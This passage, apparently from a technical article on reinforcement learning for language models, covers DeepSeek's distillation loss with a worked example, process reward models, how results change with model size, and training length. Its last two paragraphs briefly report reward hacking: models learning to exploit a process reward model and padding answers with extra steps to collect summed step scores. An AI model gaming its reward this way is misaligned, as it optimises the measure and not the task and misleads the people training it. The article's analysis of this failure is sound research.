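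According to DeepSeek, this version is noisy and often makes training unstable. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the teacher gives each 0.5. The advantage is −0.59 if the student samples the first token and +1.61 if it samples the second, while the average is −0.37. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and minimises

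$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_E(v \mid s_t)}$$

In the example this is exactly 0.37, whichever token the student samples.

Distillation credits each step according to the teacher's preference, which can differ from the step's contribution to success. If the teacher would make a mistake, this training encourages the student to make it too. Distillation also needs a teacher that is already good at the task. DeepSeek uses distillation's dense credit to combine the abilities of its teachers, which acquired much of their skill through GRPO's coarser credit.

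*DeepSeek-V4* describes a generative judge that uses rubrics to score trajectories on tasks without a simple check. Its account of post-training mentions neither rewards for single reasoning steps nor any further attempt to use PRMs. Yang and colleagues note that some researchers expect learned critics to help on long tasks, although methods without them dominate. The developers of the strongest closed models publish little about their training algorithms, so how often they use step-level credit is unknown.

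### From small models to large ones

Reinforcement learning can give different results at different model sizes. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters repeatedly failed to improve on AIME, while models of 32 billion or more improved substantially. But *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on AIME24 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. The starting model and the length of training can therefore matter as much as size.

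*ProCredit* (2026) tests credit assignment more directly by comparing two ways to distribute progress credit within an agent's turn: giving every token the same credit, or letting the credit shrink from token to token. With uniform credit, the task completion rate was 8.3 points higher at 4 billion parameters, 3.6 points higher at 9 billion, and equal at 35 billion. Results from a small model would therefore have greatly overstated how much this choice matters for the largest one, although a comparison of one design detail is little evidence about step-level credit in general.

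Training length is another obstacle. PROVER's runs lasted 100 updates and many of PURE's lasted a few hundred, while DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model for more than 10,000. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that in long training runs, the instability from fine-grained signals may outweigh their benefits. Several runs with a PRM looked good for a few hundred updates before the model learned to exploit the PRM.

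Small-model experiments are probably a better guide to how a method can fail than to how much it will gain. When step scores are positive and summed, a model of any size can raise its total by adding steps, and a larger model may learn to do this sooner. But a two-point lead on mathematics problems depends on how often the model already succeeds, how long its answers are and how well the baseline is tuned, all of which change in a large training run.
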